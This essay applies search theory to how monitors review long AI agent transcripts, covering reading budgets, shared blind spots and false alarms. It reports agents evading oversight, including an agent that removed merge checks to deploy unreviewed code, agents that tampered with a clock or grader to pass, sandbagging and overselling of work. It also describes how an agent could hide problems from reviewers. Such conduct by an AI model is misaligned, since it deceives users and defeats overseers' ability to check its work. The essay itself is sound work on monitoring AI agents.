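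Real problems may also come in clusters, because one bad decision leads to others. If all ten sat in the same short stretch of the longer transcript, a reviewer would find either all of them or none, and the chance of finding any would drop back to 9.5%.

### Where the model fits transcripts

The random-search formula is a reasonable first estimate when one passage proves the problem and the reviewer has no idea where that passage is. If some parts of a run are more likely to contain it, the reviewer can do better by putting more effort into those parts.

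The formula overestimates detection of problems that only a combination of segments reveals. If a reviewer has to read two particular segments, far apart, and remembers everything they read, the chance of having read both is roughly the square of the single-segment figure. With a million tokens of reading, that chance is 40% for a transcript of 1 million tokens and 0.9% for one of 10 million. At low coverage, doubling the transcript's length now divides the chance of detection by four.

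The formula also assumes that *q* stays the same however much the reviewer reads. Morse notes that fatigue could halve a radar operator's effective range. If a monitor's *q* likewise falls when it is given more text, detection falls faster than the formula predicts. The formula does not account for time lost to false alarms either. Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, points out that search models often ignore this time.

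If an agent tries to avoid discovery, the reviewer has to account for its strategy too. *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) explains that early search theory could concentrate on the searcher's plan because submarines were slow compared with the forces hunting them. As submarines improved, researchers turned to game theory, in which the target also chooses a strategy. If the reviewer picks segments at random after the run has ended, the agent can't gain by hiding a problem in one segment rather than another. But it can still make the problem harder to recognise, which lowers *q*, or divide it among several segments.

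### Repeated readings and shared blind spots

The assumption most likely to fail for AI monitors is that repeated looks are independent. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, warned that the methods depend on this assumption, and justified it for human vision because separate glimpses are "essentially independent trials". Two readings of the same segment by the same monitor may not be independent. If the monitor missed a falsified result the first time because it can't interpret the statistics involved, it will probably miss it again.

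Forrest's general formula for *n* looks shows where this matters:

P = 1 − (1 − *g*₁)(1 − *g*₂) … (1 − *g*ₙ)

Here *g*₂ is the chance that the second look succeeds *given that the first one failed*, and so on for later looks. If failures are pure chance, all the *g*s are equal. If some problems are harder for this reviewer than others, each failure makes it more likely that the problem is a hard one, so the *g*s shrink.

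Suppose that a monitor notices 70% of problems in one complete reading. It might be that every problem has a 70% chance of detection each time. Or the monitor might have a blind spot covering 20% of problems, which it never notices, and an 87.5% chance of noticing each of the others. One reading can't distinguish the two cases, since 0.8 × 0.875 is also 0.7, but further readings can:

| Complete readings | Detection if misses are independent | Detection with a 20% blind spot |
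|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 80.0% |

With the blind spot, *g* drops from 70% on the first reading to 29% on the second and 5% on the third. Detection levels off at 80%, so rereading can't raise it to 95%. The random-search curve also stops being a lower bound. When a reviewer with *q* = 1 reads three times the transcript's length, the curve gives 95% detection, but the true figure is 76% if that reviewer can't recognise a fifth of problems.

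A developer can test for this by running the monitor twice on the same seeded problems. If misses are independent, it should miss 9% of them both times (0.3 × 0.3). With the 20% blind spot, it would miss 21% both times.

*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of test on people, who looked for a letter T among Ls and saw each display twice. In one condition, they missed 41% of the targets the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times. They would have missed 15% both times if the misses were independent, and 36% if they were completely repeatable. Across the study's conditions, between 11% and 30% of the errors appeared to be repeatable, so a second look helped nearly as much as the independence assumption predicts. These results shouldn't be carried over to a language model rereading a transcript,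 because its settings may make it respond almost identically to identical text, in which case a second reading adds almost nothing.

A hard ceiling is the extreme case. In *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, Richardson and Belkin (1972) studied a sensor whose ability is fixed during the search but unknown beforehand, and mostly assumed that the possible values follow a gamma distribution. In the simplest version, with an average ability equal to what the planner expected, the chance of a miss under random search is 1/(1 + *E*/*L*) instead of exp(−*E*/*L*). Reaching 95% detection then takes reading effort equal to 19 times the transcript's length rather than 3. This version allows for a very wide range of abilities, but it shows how much more reading can be needed when the monitor's ability is unknown.

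Using several different models helps, though less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The measure of independence was the *effective number* of judges:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

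where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.39, nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. For a review in which one monitor's flag is enough to start an investigation, such joint failures matter more than the effective number, since they are the cases that nobody flags.

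These items were short, and people disagreed on some of them, so the figures may not apply to agent transcripts. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found correlated errors, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models they tested, even when these came from different companies. A developer who replaces a weak panel of monitors with a stronger one may therefore get fewer misses overall but a larger share that all the monitors have in common.

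## How much to read, and which parts

A reviewer often has some idea where in a transcript a problem is likely to be. If an agent mostly read documentation but struggled with a failing test for a small part of the run, it had more reason to break its instructions while working on the test. A reviewer who concentrates on segments like that one can find more problems with the same amount of reading.

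Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, asked how to divide limited effort between two related tasks for the best overall result. Koopman (1957) treated the search for a hidden object as an extension of that question. The resulting rule determines which places a planner should search heavily, lightly or not at all.

### The allocation rule

Suppose a planner divides the transcript into parts. Part *i* has *n*ᵢ segments, and the planner believes that the problem, if there is one, lies in that part with probability *p*ᵢ. Statisticians call such beliefs, held before any reading, the *prior*. If the reviewer spends *e*ᵢ segment readings on each part, and the random-search formula holds within it, the chance of finding the problem is

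P = Σ *p*ᵢ × (1 − exp(−*e*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ))

One more reading in part *i* raises P by about

(*p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) × exp(−*e*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)

The ratio *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ is the part's *density*, its probability per segment. The exponential is the chance that the reading so far would have missed a problem there. Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, describes this product as a rate of return on further effort, and the rate falls as the effort grows.

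If one part offers a higher return than another, the planner can raise P by moving a reading to it. Such moves stop helping when every part that receives any reading offers the same return, which is written λ, and no unread part offers more. Solving for the effort gives the rule:

*e*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ/(*n*ᵢλ)) if the density *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ is above λ, and *e*ᵢ = 0 otherwise

So λ is a cutoff. The planner sets it so that the readings add up to the budget, and a larger budget means a lower cutoff.

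Richardson gives a short proof that no other plan with the same number of readings or fewer has a higher detection probability. The proof defines a score, which is detection probability minus λ for each reading. The rule picks the effort that maximizes this score in each part, so no other plan can have a higher total score. A plan that uses no more readings has no more subtracted from its score, so its detection probability can't be higher either.

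### A budget of 30 readings

In the running example of 100 segments, suppose the agent spent 10 segments running and fixing tests, 30 editing other files and 60 browsing documentation. A planner who is looking for an unauthorised action gives these parts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and can pay for 30 segment readings. (All these figures are invented.)

The reviewer starts with the testing segments because their density is 0.07, more than ten times that of the editing segments. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives, for two regions, the point at which the second also becomes worth searching. Here that happens after 23.5 readings, when 0.07 × exp(−*e*/10) has fallen to 0.0067, the density of the editing segments. The reviewer splits the remaining 6.5 readings between the two parts in proportion to their length, a quarter to testing and three quarters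 to editing. This leaves λ at 0.0057, so the reviewer doesn't read the browsing segments, whose density is only 0.0017.

| Part | Segments | Prior probability | Readings | Coverage | Detection if the problem is there | Share of the missed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 10 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 2.51 | 92% | 17% |
| Editing | 30 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 0.16 | 15% | 52% |
| Browsing | 60 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 31% |

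The overall detection probability is 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.15, or about 67%. Spreading the 30 readings evenly would give every part a coverage of 0.3 and a detection probability of 26%.

Nearly all of that gain comes from knowing that the testing segments matter most, so a planner with a good idea of where to look doesn't need to solve the equation exactly. Using all 30 readings on testing would give 66.5%, and dividing them in proportion to the prior (21, 6 and 3) would give 65.5%.

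The last column shows where the problem is likely to be if the review misses it. The chance of a miss is 33%, made up of 5.7 percentage points in testing, 17 in editing and 10 in browsing. Testing was by far the most likely place before the review, but a problem that the review missed is three times as likely to be in the editing segments as in the testing ones.

Per segment, though, testing and editing are now equally suspicious, because the rule stops only when their returns are equal. The U.S. Coast Guard manual describes the same effect at sea, where the best search flattens the peak of a probability map into a plateau, then widens and lowers it. If the developer later adds 20 readings, 5 should go to testing and 15 to editing. The totals then match the plan that would have been best if all 50 readings had been budgeted at the start. In general, splitting a budget into stages loses nothing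 if the planner optimises each stage and accounts for earlier reading, a result the manual calls the additive principle.

The principle assumes that reading a segment reveals only whether the problem is there, but transcripts often reveal more. If an agent complains in segment 12 that a permission check keeps blocking it, the reviewer has a reason to look closely at segment 13. Planning in stages is then better than fixing the whole plan in advance, because the reviewer can revise the prior as clues turn up.

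### Whole segments and better readers

Reviewers usually read whole segments, and the same reasoning applies if they rank each possible reading by how much it would add to the detection probability. If a reviewer notices 70% of problems in one reading and misses are independent between readings, the first reading of a testing segment adds 4.9 percentage points, a second adds 1.5 and a third adds 0.44. The first reading of an editing segment adds 0.47, slightly more than a third reading of a testing segment. With 30 readings, the reviewer does best by reading every testing segment twice and ten editing segments once, which gives a detection probability of 68%.

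Rereading is worth less if the reviewer has a blind spot. With the 20% blind spot described earlier, the second reading of a testing segment adds only 0.61 points. The best plan happens to stay the same, but it now detects 60%.

An error-free reviewer who marks off each segment after reading it has no reason to reread anything. Reading the 10 testing segments and 20 of the editing segments would give 0.7 + 0.2 × 20/30, or 83%, compared with 30% for 30 segments chosen at random from the whole transcript.

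How far to concentrate the effort therefore depends on the detection function. De Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) extended the method to detection functions of any form, because the exponential form suited many military searches but had drawbacks elsewhere. Engler mentions oil exploration and mine prospecting as searches where the exponential form is invalid.

In an example from the U.S. Coast Guard manual, the target has a 50% chance of being in the central 36% of an area, and the searchers have enough effort to cover half the area once. With a sensor that never misses a target it passes over, they succeed 50% of the time if they spread the effort over the whole area, and 61% if they search only the half around the centre. Under the random-search formula, concentrating on that half slightly lowers success, from 39% to 38%, because the looks overlap more in the smaller area.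 Under the same formula, covering the centre more heavily while still searching the edge would raise success to 42%.

### When the prior is wrong

The 67% depends on the planner's beliefs about where the problem is likely to be. If the problem is in fact equally likely to be in any of the 100 segments, including the testing segments, the same plan detects it with probability 0.1 × 92% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.6 × 0%, or about 14%. That is roughly half of what spreading the reading evenly would achieve. The planner could not discover this from the review and would still calculate 67%.

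Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. The *subjective* detection probability is an average over all the places where the planner thinks the target might be, weighted by the prior. The *true* detection probability is the chance of finding the target where it actually is, given the effort spent there. In the worked case, the subjective figure is 67%, while the true figure is 92%, 15% or 0%, depending on which part contains the problem. (The 14% is also an average over locations, but with a different prior.)

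Nobody can choose the plan with the highest true detection probability because, as Hong points out, that plan would spend the whole budget at the target's actual location, and a planner who knew the location would not need to search. Hong had earlier proved that, under mild conditions, whatever prior the best plan is based on, some other prior would lead to a plan with a higher true detection probability at every moment. The allocation rule still makes the best use of what the planner believes, but "our review has a 67% chance of finding a problem" is partly a statement about those beliefs, and a reader is entitled to ask where they came from.

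The choice of plan matters most when colleagues disagree. Suppose that one colleague believes in the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, another thinks every segment equally likely, and the planner trusts them equally. The planner could average their beliefs and find the best plan for the result. Alternatively, the planner could find the best plan for each colleague and average the two plans. The true detection probabilities are:

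| Where the problem is | Best plan for the first colleague | Average the beliefs | Average the plans | Even reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 92% | 85% | 76% | 26% |
| Editing | 15% | 30% | 21% | 26% |
| Browsing | 0% | almost 0% | 14% | 26% |

Averaging the beliefs necessarily gives the higher subjective detection probability, 42% against 40%, but it leaves the reviewer almost no chance of detecting a problem in the browsing segments. Averaging the plans gives a 58% chance of detection if the first colleague is right and a 22% chance if the second is. For a planner who distrusts the prior, two percentage points seem a small loss in exchange for some chance of detection everywhere. Hong gives other cases in which averaging the plans does better at the target's actual location.

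Errors in the prior matter less with a larger budget. Hong proves that the true detection probability of the best plan approaches 1 as the effort grows without limit, provided that the prior doesn't rule out the target's actual location and that enough effort at any location would find a target there. In the worked case, the browsing segments are first read once the budget passes 79 readings. With 300 readings, detection is 99.7% in testing, 97% in editing and 89% in browsing. Both conditions can fail in transcript review. A planner who gives some part a probability of zero will never send a reviewer there, and more reading doesn't help with a problem that the reviewer can't recognise.

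### When the location may be chosen against the searcher

A prior based on past runs is useful if problems keep turning up in the same sorts of places, but less so if where they occur may depend on how reviewers search. Game theorists study the extreme case, in which a *hider* picks the location to make detection as unlikely as possible and a *searcher* divides up the search effort without knowing the location.

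*Search Models with Continuous Effort Under Various Criteria* (Nakai, 1988) solves this game for a searcher who can divide effort among several boxes in any proportions. The best plan makes the chance of a miss the same in every box. If segments are equally easy to read, this plan covers the transcript evenly and guarantees a 26% chance of detecting the problem with 30 readings, wherever it is.

Even coverage guarantees a 26% chance of detection, and no plan can guarantee more. Any uneven plan leaves some part with coverage below 0.3, and a problem in that part has less than a 26% chance of detection. A hider who picks a segment uniformly at random also limits every plan to 26% or less, because reading has diminishing returns and uneven coverage therefore wastes effort.

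Nakai's solution allocates effort in inverse proportion to how easily the searcher detects something in a segment, so harder segments get more. If 20 of the 100 segments are dense statistical output, where a reading is half as effective, a reviewer with 30 readings gives those 20 a coverage of 0.5 and the other 80 a coverage of 0.25. A problem then has a 22% chance of being detected whichever segment it is in. Under the allocation rule with a fixed prior, difficult segments can lose effort because each reading there is less effective. In the game, covering them lightly would lower the guaranteed chance of detection.

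A reviewer who reads whole segments also has to choose them unpredictably. An error-free reviewer who always reads the same 30 of 100 segments never finds a problem in the other 70, so the guaranteed chance of detection is zero. Drawing 30 segments at random for each review raises it to 30%. The average amount of reading is the same, and the improvement comes entirely from nobody being able to know the selection beforehand.

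Related games have no fixed budget and measure how long it takes to find the hider. *A review of minimum cost box searching games (2025)* covers the case of identical boxes and a searcher who never misses. The hider does best by choosing each box with equal probability, and the searcher does best by opening the boxes in a random order, with every order equally likely. When boxes differ in how long they take to search and how easily the searcher overlooks the hider, the best strategy generally mixes several search sequences. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023), in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, identify some cases in which a single fixed sequence is just as good. Those cases don't help a reviewer who can read only 30 of 100 segments, because 70 remain unread even if the sequence would eventually reach them all.

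If the prior was right, choosing the guarantee lowers detection from 67% to 26%. Averaging the even plan with the best plan for the prior, as in the disagreement between colleagues, guarantees 14% detection and gives 58% if the prior is right. A planner has to judge how likely the location is to depend on the review itself. Past frequencies are probably a good guide for an agent that makes careless mistakes, but they are a weak one when the claim has to convince someone who suspects deliberate concealment.

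### Reading to certify absence

A reviewer who wants to find a problem should read the parts of the transcript where problems seem likely. But someone else may not share the reviewer's assumptions about where those parts are, so certifying to them that there is no problem requires a high probability of detecting one anywhere in the transcript.

Random reading needs a coverage of about 3.0 for 95% detection, so requiring 95% in every segment of the running example takes 300 segment readings. Prior beliefs about where the problem is don't reduce this number, because the requirement applies to unlikely segments as much as to likely ones.

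If the planner requires only 95% *on average over the prior*, the allocation rule achieves it with 199 readings. That saves a third of the effort, but the probability of detection is 99% in testing, 93% in editing and only 70% in browsing. Someone who accepts the prior may reasonably be satisfied with this, but someone who doesn't can object that the reviewer would miss a problem three times in ten in the browsing segments, which make up 60 of the 100.

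The two aims lead to very different uses of a small budget. With 30 readings, a reviewer can detect 67% of problems in the whole run, if the prior is right, but no plan can give 95% assurance that the whole run is free of them. The same 30 readings would give 95% assurance for the testing segments alone. A developer with little money for reading may therefore do better to certify a narrow claim, such as "the agent took no unauthorised action while it was working on the tests", than to make a broad claim with weak support. The narrow claim gives no assurance about the other 90 segments.

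### When reading stops being worth its cost

The budget itself is also a choice. Let *r* be the prior chance that the run contains a problem, *K* the cost of missing it, and *c* the cost of reading one token. Suppose that the planner doesn't know where in the transcript the problem might be. Reading *E* tokens of a transcript of length *L* then has an expected total cost of

*cE* + *rK* × exp(−*E*/*L*)

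The first term is the price of the reading, and the second is the expected loss from a miss. One more token costs *c* and lowers the expected loss by (*rK*/*L*) × exp(−*E*/*L*). Reading is worthwhile until the two are equal, which gives

*E* = *L* × ln(*rK*/(*cL*))

and a detection probability of 1 − *cL*/(*rK*). The product *cL* is the price of one complete reading, and *rK* is the expected loss if nobody reads anything. When one complete reading costs as much as that expected loss, the formula gives *E* = 0. For anything longer, the best budget remains zero, because even the first token costs more than it is expected to save.

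Take an expected loss of $100, for instance a 1% chance of a problem that would cost $10,000 to miss, and a monitor that costs $5 per million tokens:

| Transcript length (tokens) | Best effort (tokens) | Detection | Cost of reading | Expected loss from a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.0 million | 95% | $15 | $5 |
| 2 million | 4.6 million | 90% | $23 | $10 |
| 5 million | 6.9 million | 75% | $35 | $25 |
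| 10 million | 6.9 million | 50% | $35 | $50 |
| 15 million | 4.3 million | 25% | $22 | $75 |
| 20 million | 0 | 0% | $0 | $100 |

The best amount to read grows with the length of the transcript at first, because there is more to check. It peaks for transcripts of about 7.4 million tokens and then falls, because each token read is less likely to contain the problem as the transcript gets longer. At 20 million tokens, a developer who minimises expected cost reads nothing. That may be a sensible business decision, but it provides no evidence that the problem is absent and does not reduce the expected loss.

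Human reading reaches this point much sooner. At 50 hours per million tokens and $50 an hour, one complete reading costs $2,500. For a million-token transcript, the expected loss has to exceed that amount to justify any reading, and reach $50,000 to justify 95% detection.

Planners rarely know *r* or *K* precisely, and errors in these estimates matter most for long transcripts. If the expected loss is $50 instead of $100, the best detection probability falls from 95% to 90% for a million-token transcript, but from 50% to zero for a 10-million-token one. A planner who somewhat underestimates the expected loss on a long transcript will decide against any review.

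#### How knowing where to look changes the budget

Knowledge of likely locations keeps reading worthwhile for much longer. Suppose that, at every length, a tenth of the transcript holds the problem with probability 0.7, another three tenths with 0.2, and the rest with 0.1. The planner now applies the cost test to each part separately and reads a part only if its density is high enough to pay for the first reading:

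| Transcript length (tokens) | Detection without knowledge of location | Detection with it | Best effort with it (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 95% | 95% | 2.0 million |
| 10 million | 50% | 70% | 3.5 million |
| 20 million | 0% | 60% | 3.9 million |

Knowing where to look saves money on the shortest transcript but doesn't raise detection. On the longest, it allows 60% detection, whereas without it there would be no review at all. With this knowledge, some reading is still worth its cost until the transcript reaches 140 million tokens. Software that picks out suspicious steps could supply it cheaply. However, the detection figures are subjective, and the true ones may be far lower if the prior is wrong.

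#### Stopping during the review

A reviewer can decide when to stop while reading, instead of fixing the budget in advance. *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process* (Iida, 1984) studies a searcher who earns a reward for finding a target and can give up at any time. If the reward is the same everywhere, the searcher should stop when the expected reward from a little more effort falls below its cost, and shouldn't start if it is already below. The best fixed budget follows from nearly the same comparison, but differs slightly because Iida's searcher stops incurring costs once they find the target, and because Iida assumes that a target exists.

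When rewards differ between places, looking only one step ahead can be a mistake. In one of Iida's examples, a target has a 45% chance of being in a first box, where finding it earns 2 and a unit of effort costs 1. Otherwise it is in a second box, where finding it earns 0.8 and a unit of effort costs 0.45. At first, each unit of spending returns only 0.90 in the first box and 0.98 in the second, so neither seems worth searching. But the best plan is to start with the second box. If that search fails, the probability that the target is in the first box rises to 69%, and a unit of spending there returns 1.38. Overall, the plan leaves the searcher slightly ahead on average.

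If an investigator knows that an intrusion occurred somewhere in a set of transcripts, ruling out one place makes it more likely to be in the others, which is a reason to keep reading. In a routine review there may be no problem at all, so each clean segment also makes it less likely that the reviewer will find anything by continuing. Finding nothing at first is therefore a weaker reason to go on than it is for the investigator.

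#### If the risk grows with the transcript

The collapse at 20 million tokens depends on the expected loss staying at $100 however long the run is. If problems instead occur at a constant rate per token, *r* grows in proportion to *L*. The ratio *rK*/(*cL*) then stays constant, and so does the best detection probability.

With an expected loss of $100 *per million tokens*, a planner should aim for 95% detection at every length and read the transcript about three times over. For 20 million tokens, that means 60 million tokens of reading at a cost of $300, where the planner with a fixed risk would spend nothing. (In very long runs, *r* would exceed 1, so the expected number of problems takes its place and *K* becomes the cost of missing each one.)

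Anyone setting a review budget would benefit from data on how often problems occur in runs of different lengths. If the rate per token stays constant as runs get longer, reading budgets should grow in proportion to transcript length. If the rate per run stays constant instead, the case for reading weakens as runs get longer, unless reading takes less effort or planners get better at telling where to look.

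## How false alarms multiply with length

The reading plans so far have assumed that the reviewer flags only real problems. Real reviewers also flag harmless segments, and a longer transcript gives them more chances to do so. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of clean segments, independently from one segment to the next. A clean run of *n* segments then gets through without a flag with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

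| Segments in a clean run | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

A developer who tested this reviewer on short runs would think it reliable. In the running example of 100 segments, it flags nearly two clean runs in three. At 1,000 segments, practically every run gets a flag, so having one is worthless as evidence. Somebody still has to check the flagged segments. A clean run of 1,000 segments has about ten of them, which take five hours to read at half an hour each.

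### Why the threshold has to rise

A monitor usually gives a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. The tolerable number of false alarms depends on who has to check them. METR's *MALT* (2025), which describes a set of labelled transcripts for testing monitors, estimates that METR's staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of runs in a typical evaluation.

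Suppose a developer holds the false-alarm rate at 5% of clean runs while the runs get longer. The reviewer gives every segment a suspicion score. Clean segments score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and segments that contain a problem score 3 on average, with the same spread. The scores are normally distributed and independent of each other. This reviewer is good, because a problem segment outscores a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time.

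For a run of 100 segments, the developer can work out the consequences in three steps:

1. All 100 clean segments have to stay below the threshold with probability 0.95. If α is the false alarm rate per segment, then (1 − α)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95, which gives α = 0.051%, or one clean segment in about 1,950.
2. In a normal distribution, a clean segment exceeds a score of 3.28 with that probability, so 3.28 is the threshold.
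3. A problem segment scores 3 on average, so it has to land 0.28 above its own average to be noticed. That happens 39% of the time.

The same steps for other lengths give:

| Segments in the run | Permitted false alarm rate per segment | Threshold | Chance of flagging the problem segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 2.57 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.051% | 3.28 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 3.88 | 19% |

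The reviewer reads every segment equally well in the first row and the last. Detection falls only because the longer run contains more harmless segments, any of which might look suspicious by chance. If a monitor also reads worse as its input grows, detection falls further.

The reviewer can also mistakenly flag a harmless segment in a run that contains a problem. Counting these accidental flags, the reviewer flags 42% of 100-segment runs that contain a problem. But an accidental flag leads to the problem only if someone then searches the rest of the run.

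To keep detection at 91%, the developer would need a better reviewer, with a gap of 4.6 standard deviations for 100 segments and 5.2 for 1,000. The required gap grows slowly, so improving the reviewer can make up for a large increase in transcript length.

Reading fewer segments can also improve detection. In the earlier example, the problem had a 0.7 probability of being in one of the 10 segments where the agent ran tests. A reviewer who reads only those 10 can use the lower threshold of 2.57 and finds the problem with probability 0.7 × 67%, or 47%, compared with 39% for reading all 100 segments with one threshold. When false alarms are limited, reading the unlikely segments can therefore reduce the overall chance of finding the problem, at least if the planner is right about where problems tend to be.

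### How much depends on the assumptions

Assuming independence probably makes the figures too pessimistic for some monitors, because false alarms may cluster in certain runs. Suppose that 5% of clean runs involve something that triggers false alarms, such as legitimate work with passwords, and that the monitor flags a fifth of the segments in those runs and none in the others. It still flags 1% of clean segments overall, but only 5% of clean runs of 100 segments instead of 63%. A developer therefore can't reliably calculate the rate per run from the rate per segment, and should measure the rate per run directly on clean runs of the relevant length.

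The assumption that scores are normally distributed matters most at the extremes. In a run of 1,000 segments, the threshold can flag only about one clean segment in 19,500. At 10,000 tokens per segment, the developer would have to run the monitor on nearly 200 million tokens of clean transcript to see one false alarm at that threshold, and on several times as many to estimate the rate. A threshold set from a smaller test relies on an assumption about how the most extreme scores are distributed.

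Some monitors produce scores that are too coarse for a developer to adjust the threshold this finely. METR asked its monitors for a score from 0 to 10, and the scores rarely fell between the two extremes. If harmless segments and real problems both receive a 10, no threshold separates them.

The calculation also assumes a single problem segment. If a 100-segment run contained five and their scores were independent, the chance of flagging at least one of them would again be 91%.

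### How many of the flags are real

The people who check flags mostly want to know how many of them will turn out to be real. That depends on the monitor and on prevalence. If *p* is the prevalence, *d* the share of problem runs that the monitor flags and *f* its false alarm rate per clean run, then

share of flagged runs with a problem = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A developer can estimate a realistic prevalence from ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for Transluce, an organisation that makes software for analysing agent behaviour. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each session for two behaviours. *Overselling* means leading the user to believe the work is more complete or better checked than it is. *Monitor evasion* means weakening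 a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

One project required a review and a passing test before anyone could merge code into its main version. In a severe case of evasion, the agent removed both requirements, merged its own code and immediately restored the requirements. The project's software then automatically deployed the unreviewed code. The judge found severe evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions.

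Take 10,000 sessions at that prevalence, and a monitor that detects 91% of problem sessions and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Of the 190 sessions with a problem, it flags 173. Of the 9,810 without one, it flags 491. Only 173 of the 664 flags, or 26%, are real, even though the monitor is right about nearly 95% of all sessions. Other rates from the study give very different mixtures:

| Behaviour and source | Prevalence | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
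|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overselling, SWE-chat | 34.7% | 3,158 | 327 | 91% |
| Any overselling, Transluce | 5.7% | 519 | 472 | 52% |
| Severe evasion, SWE-chat | 1.9% | 173 | 491 | 26% |
| Severe overselling, Transluce | 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The monitor is the same in every row, but it would seem excellent to someone looking for any overselling in SWE-chat and nearly useless to someone looking for severe overselling at Transluce.

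When transcripts are longer, a smaller share of flags are real. If the same 10,000 runs had 100 segments each and the developer held false alarms at 5% of runs, the reviewer in the earlier table would flag the problem in 74 runs instead of 173. There would still be 491 false alarms, so 13% of the flags would be real. If the developer instead kept a 1% false alarm rate per segment, the reviewer would catch 142 of the 190 problems, but the developer would also have to clear about 6,200 harmless runs.

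#### How far to trust the prevalence figures

A prevalence measured by a monitor includes the monitor's errors. If the judge had wrongly flagged 1% of the problem-free sessions as severe evasion, about half of the reported 1.9% would be false alarms. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes how the team tried to prevent this. They ran the judge on 100 random sessions, checked the severe cases by hand and rewrote its instructions. They then had a second model argue that each severe case was innocent, and used the disagreements to revise the instructions again. They also told the judge to treat unclear evidence as not severe. These precautions make undercounting more likely, so the true rate of severe cases could be higher or lower than the reported one.

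Prevalence also varies widely between users. According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects contained explicit code review rules that an agent could evade. Prevalence may therefore be much higher than the 1.9% average in a company with many such rules, and a planner who uses that average could badly misjudge how many flags will be real.

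The judge was worse at spotting lies by omission than active misbehaviour, as were the models that checked clinical notes, and the team chose not to measure laziness. These figures therefore cover the kinds of misbehaviour that are easier to show and are a poor guide to how often agents leave required work undone.

### What monitors achieve on labelled transcripts

METR built the MALT dataset because it had begun using monitors in its evaluations without a set of known cases to test them on. The dataset holds 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand, judging 1,014 harmless and finding some behaviour of interest in 1,676. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are harmless but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. It tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

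The tests covered two behaviours. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score by bypassing or ignoring a task's constraints, and METR found 103 cases that had occurred without prompting. *Sandbagging* means underperforming on purpose. METR found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, so it instructed a model to sabotage or refuse tasks, then had another model remove references to those instructions from the first model's reasoning.

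The monitor read each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk to provide the task context. With false alarms on 5% of runs, METR's best monitors detected 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR measured the false alarm rate on whole runs, so the 5% already accounts for false alarms accumulating across chunks in transcripts of this length. The same rate would not apply to runs ten times as long.

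Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor had little effect on detection of reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code, but it noticeably lowered detection of sandbagging. METR warns that subtle sandbagging might look like the work of a weaker model and leave no evidence in any single transcript.

Some of the misses were not caused by a strict threshold. In one run, an agent was supposed to make a program faster but instead altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in its code described the trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. In the model with normally distributed scores, a developer can catch more problems by accepting more false alarms, but catching a problem that scores 0 requires flagging everything.

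A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with METR's original prompt in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). They used two of METR's monitors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also added a second dataset of risky actions agents had taken for real users. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will label them without a change to the prompt.

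At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every monitor caught a run in which OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its work to always give a pass. This run was fairly easy to catch because o3 had written in its reasoning that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking as 98% and the range for sandbagging as 71% to 81%. METR's best result for reward hacking was previously 87%. The 98% is weak evidence that monitors now miss almost nothing, because with only about a hundred natural examples, a different selection of runs can shift the figure by several points.

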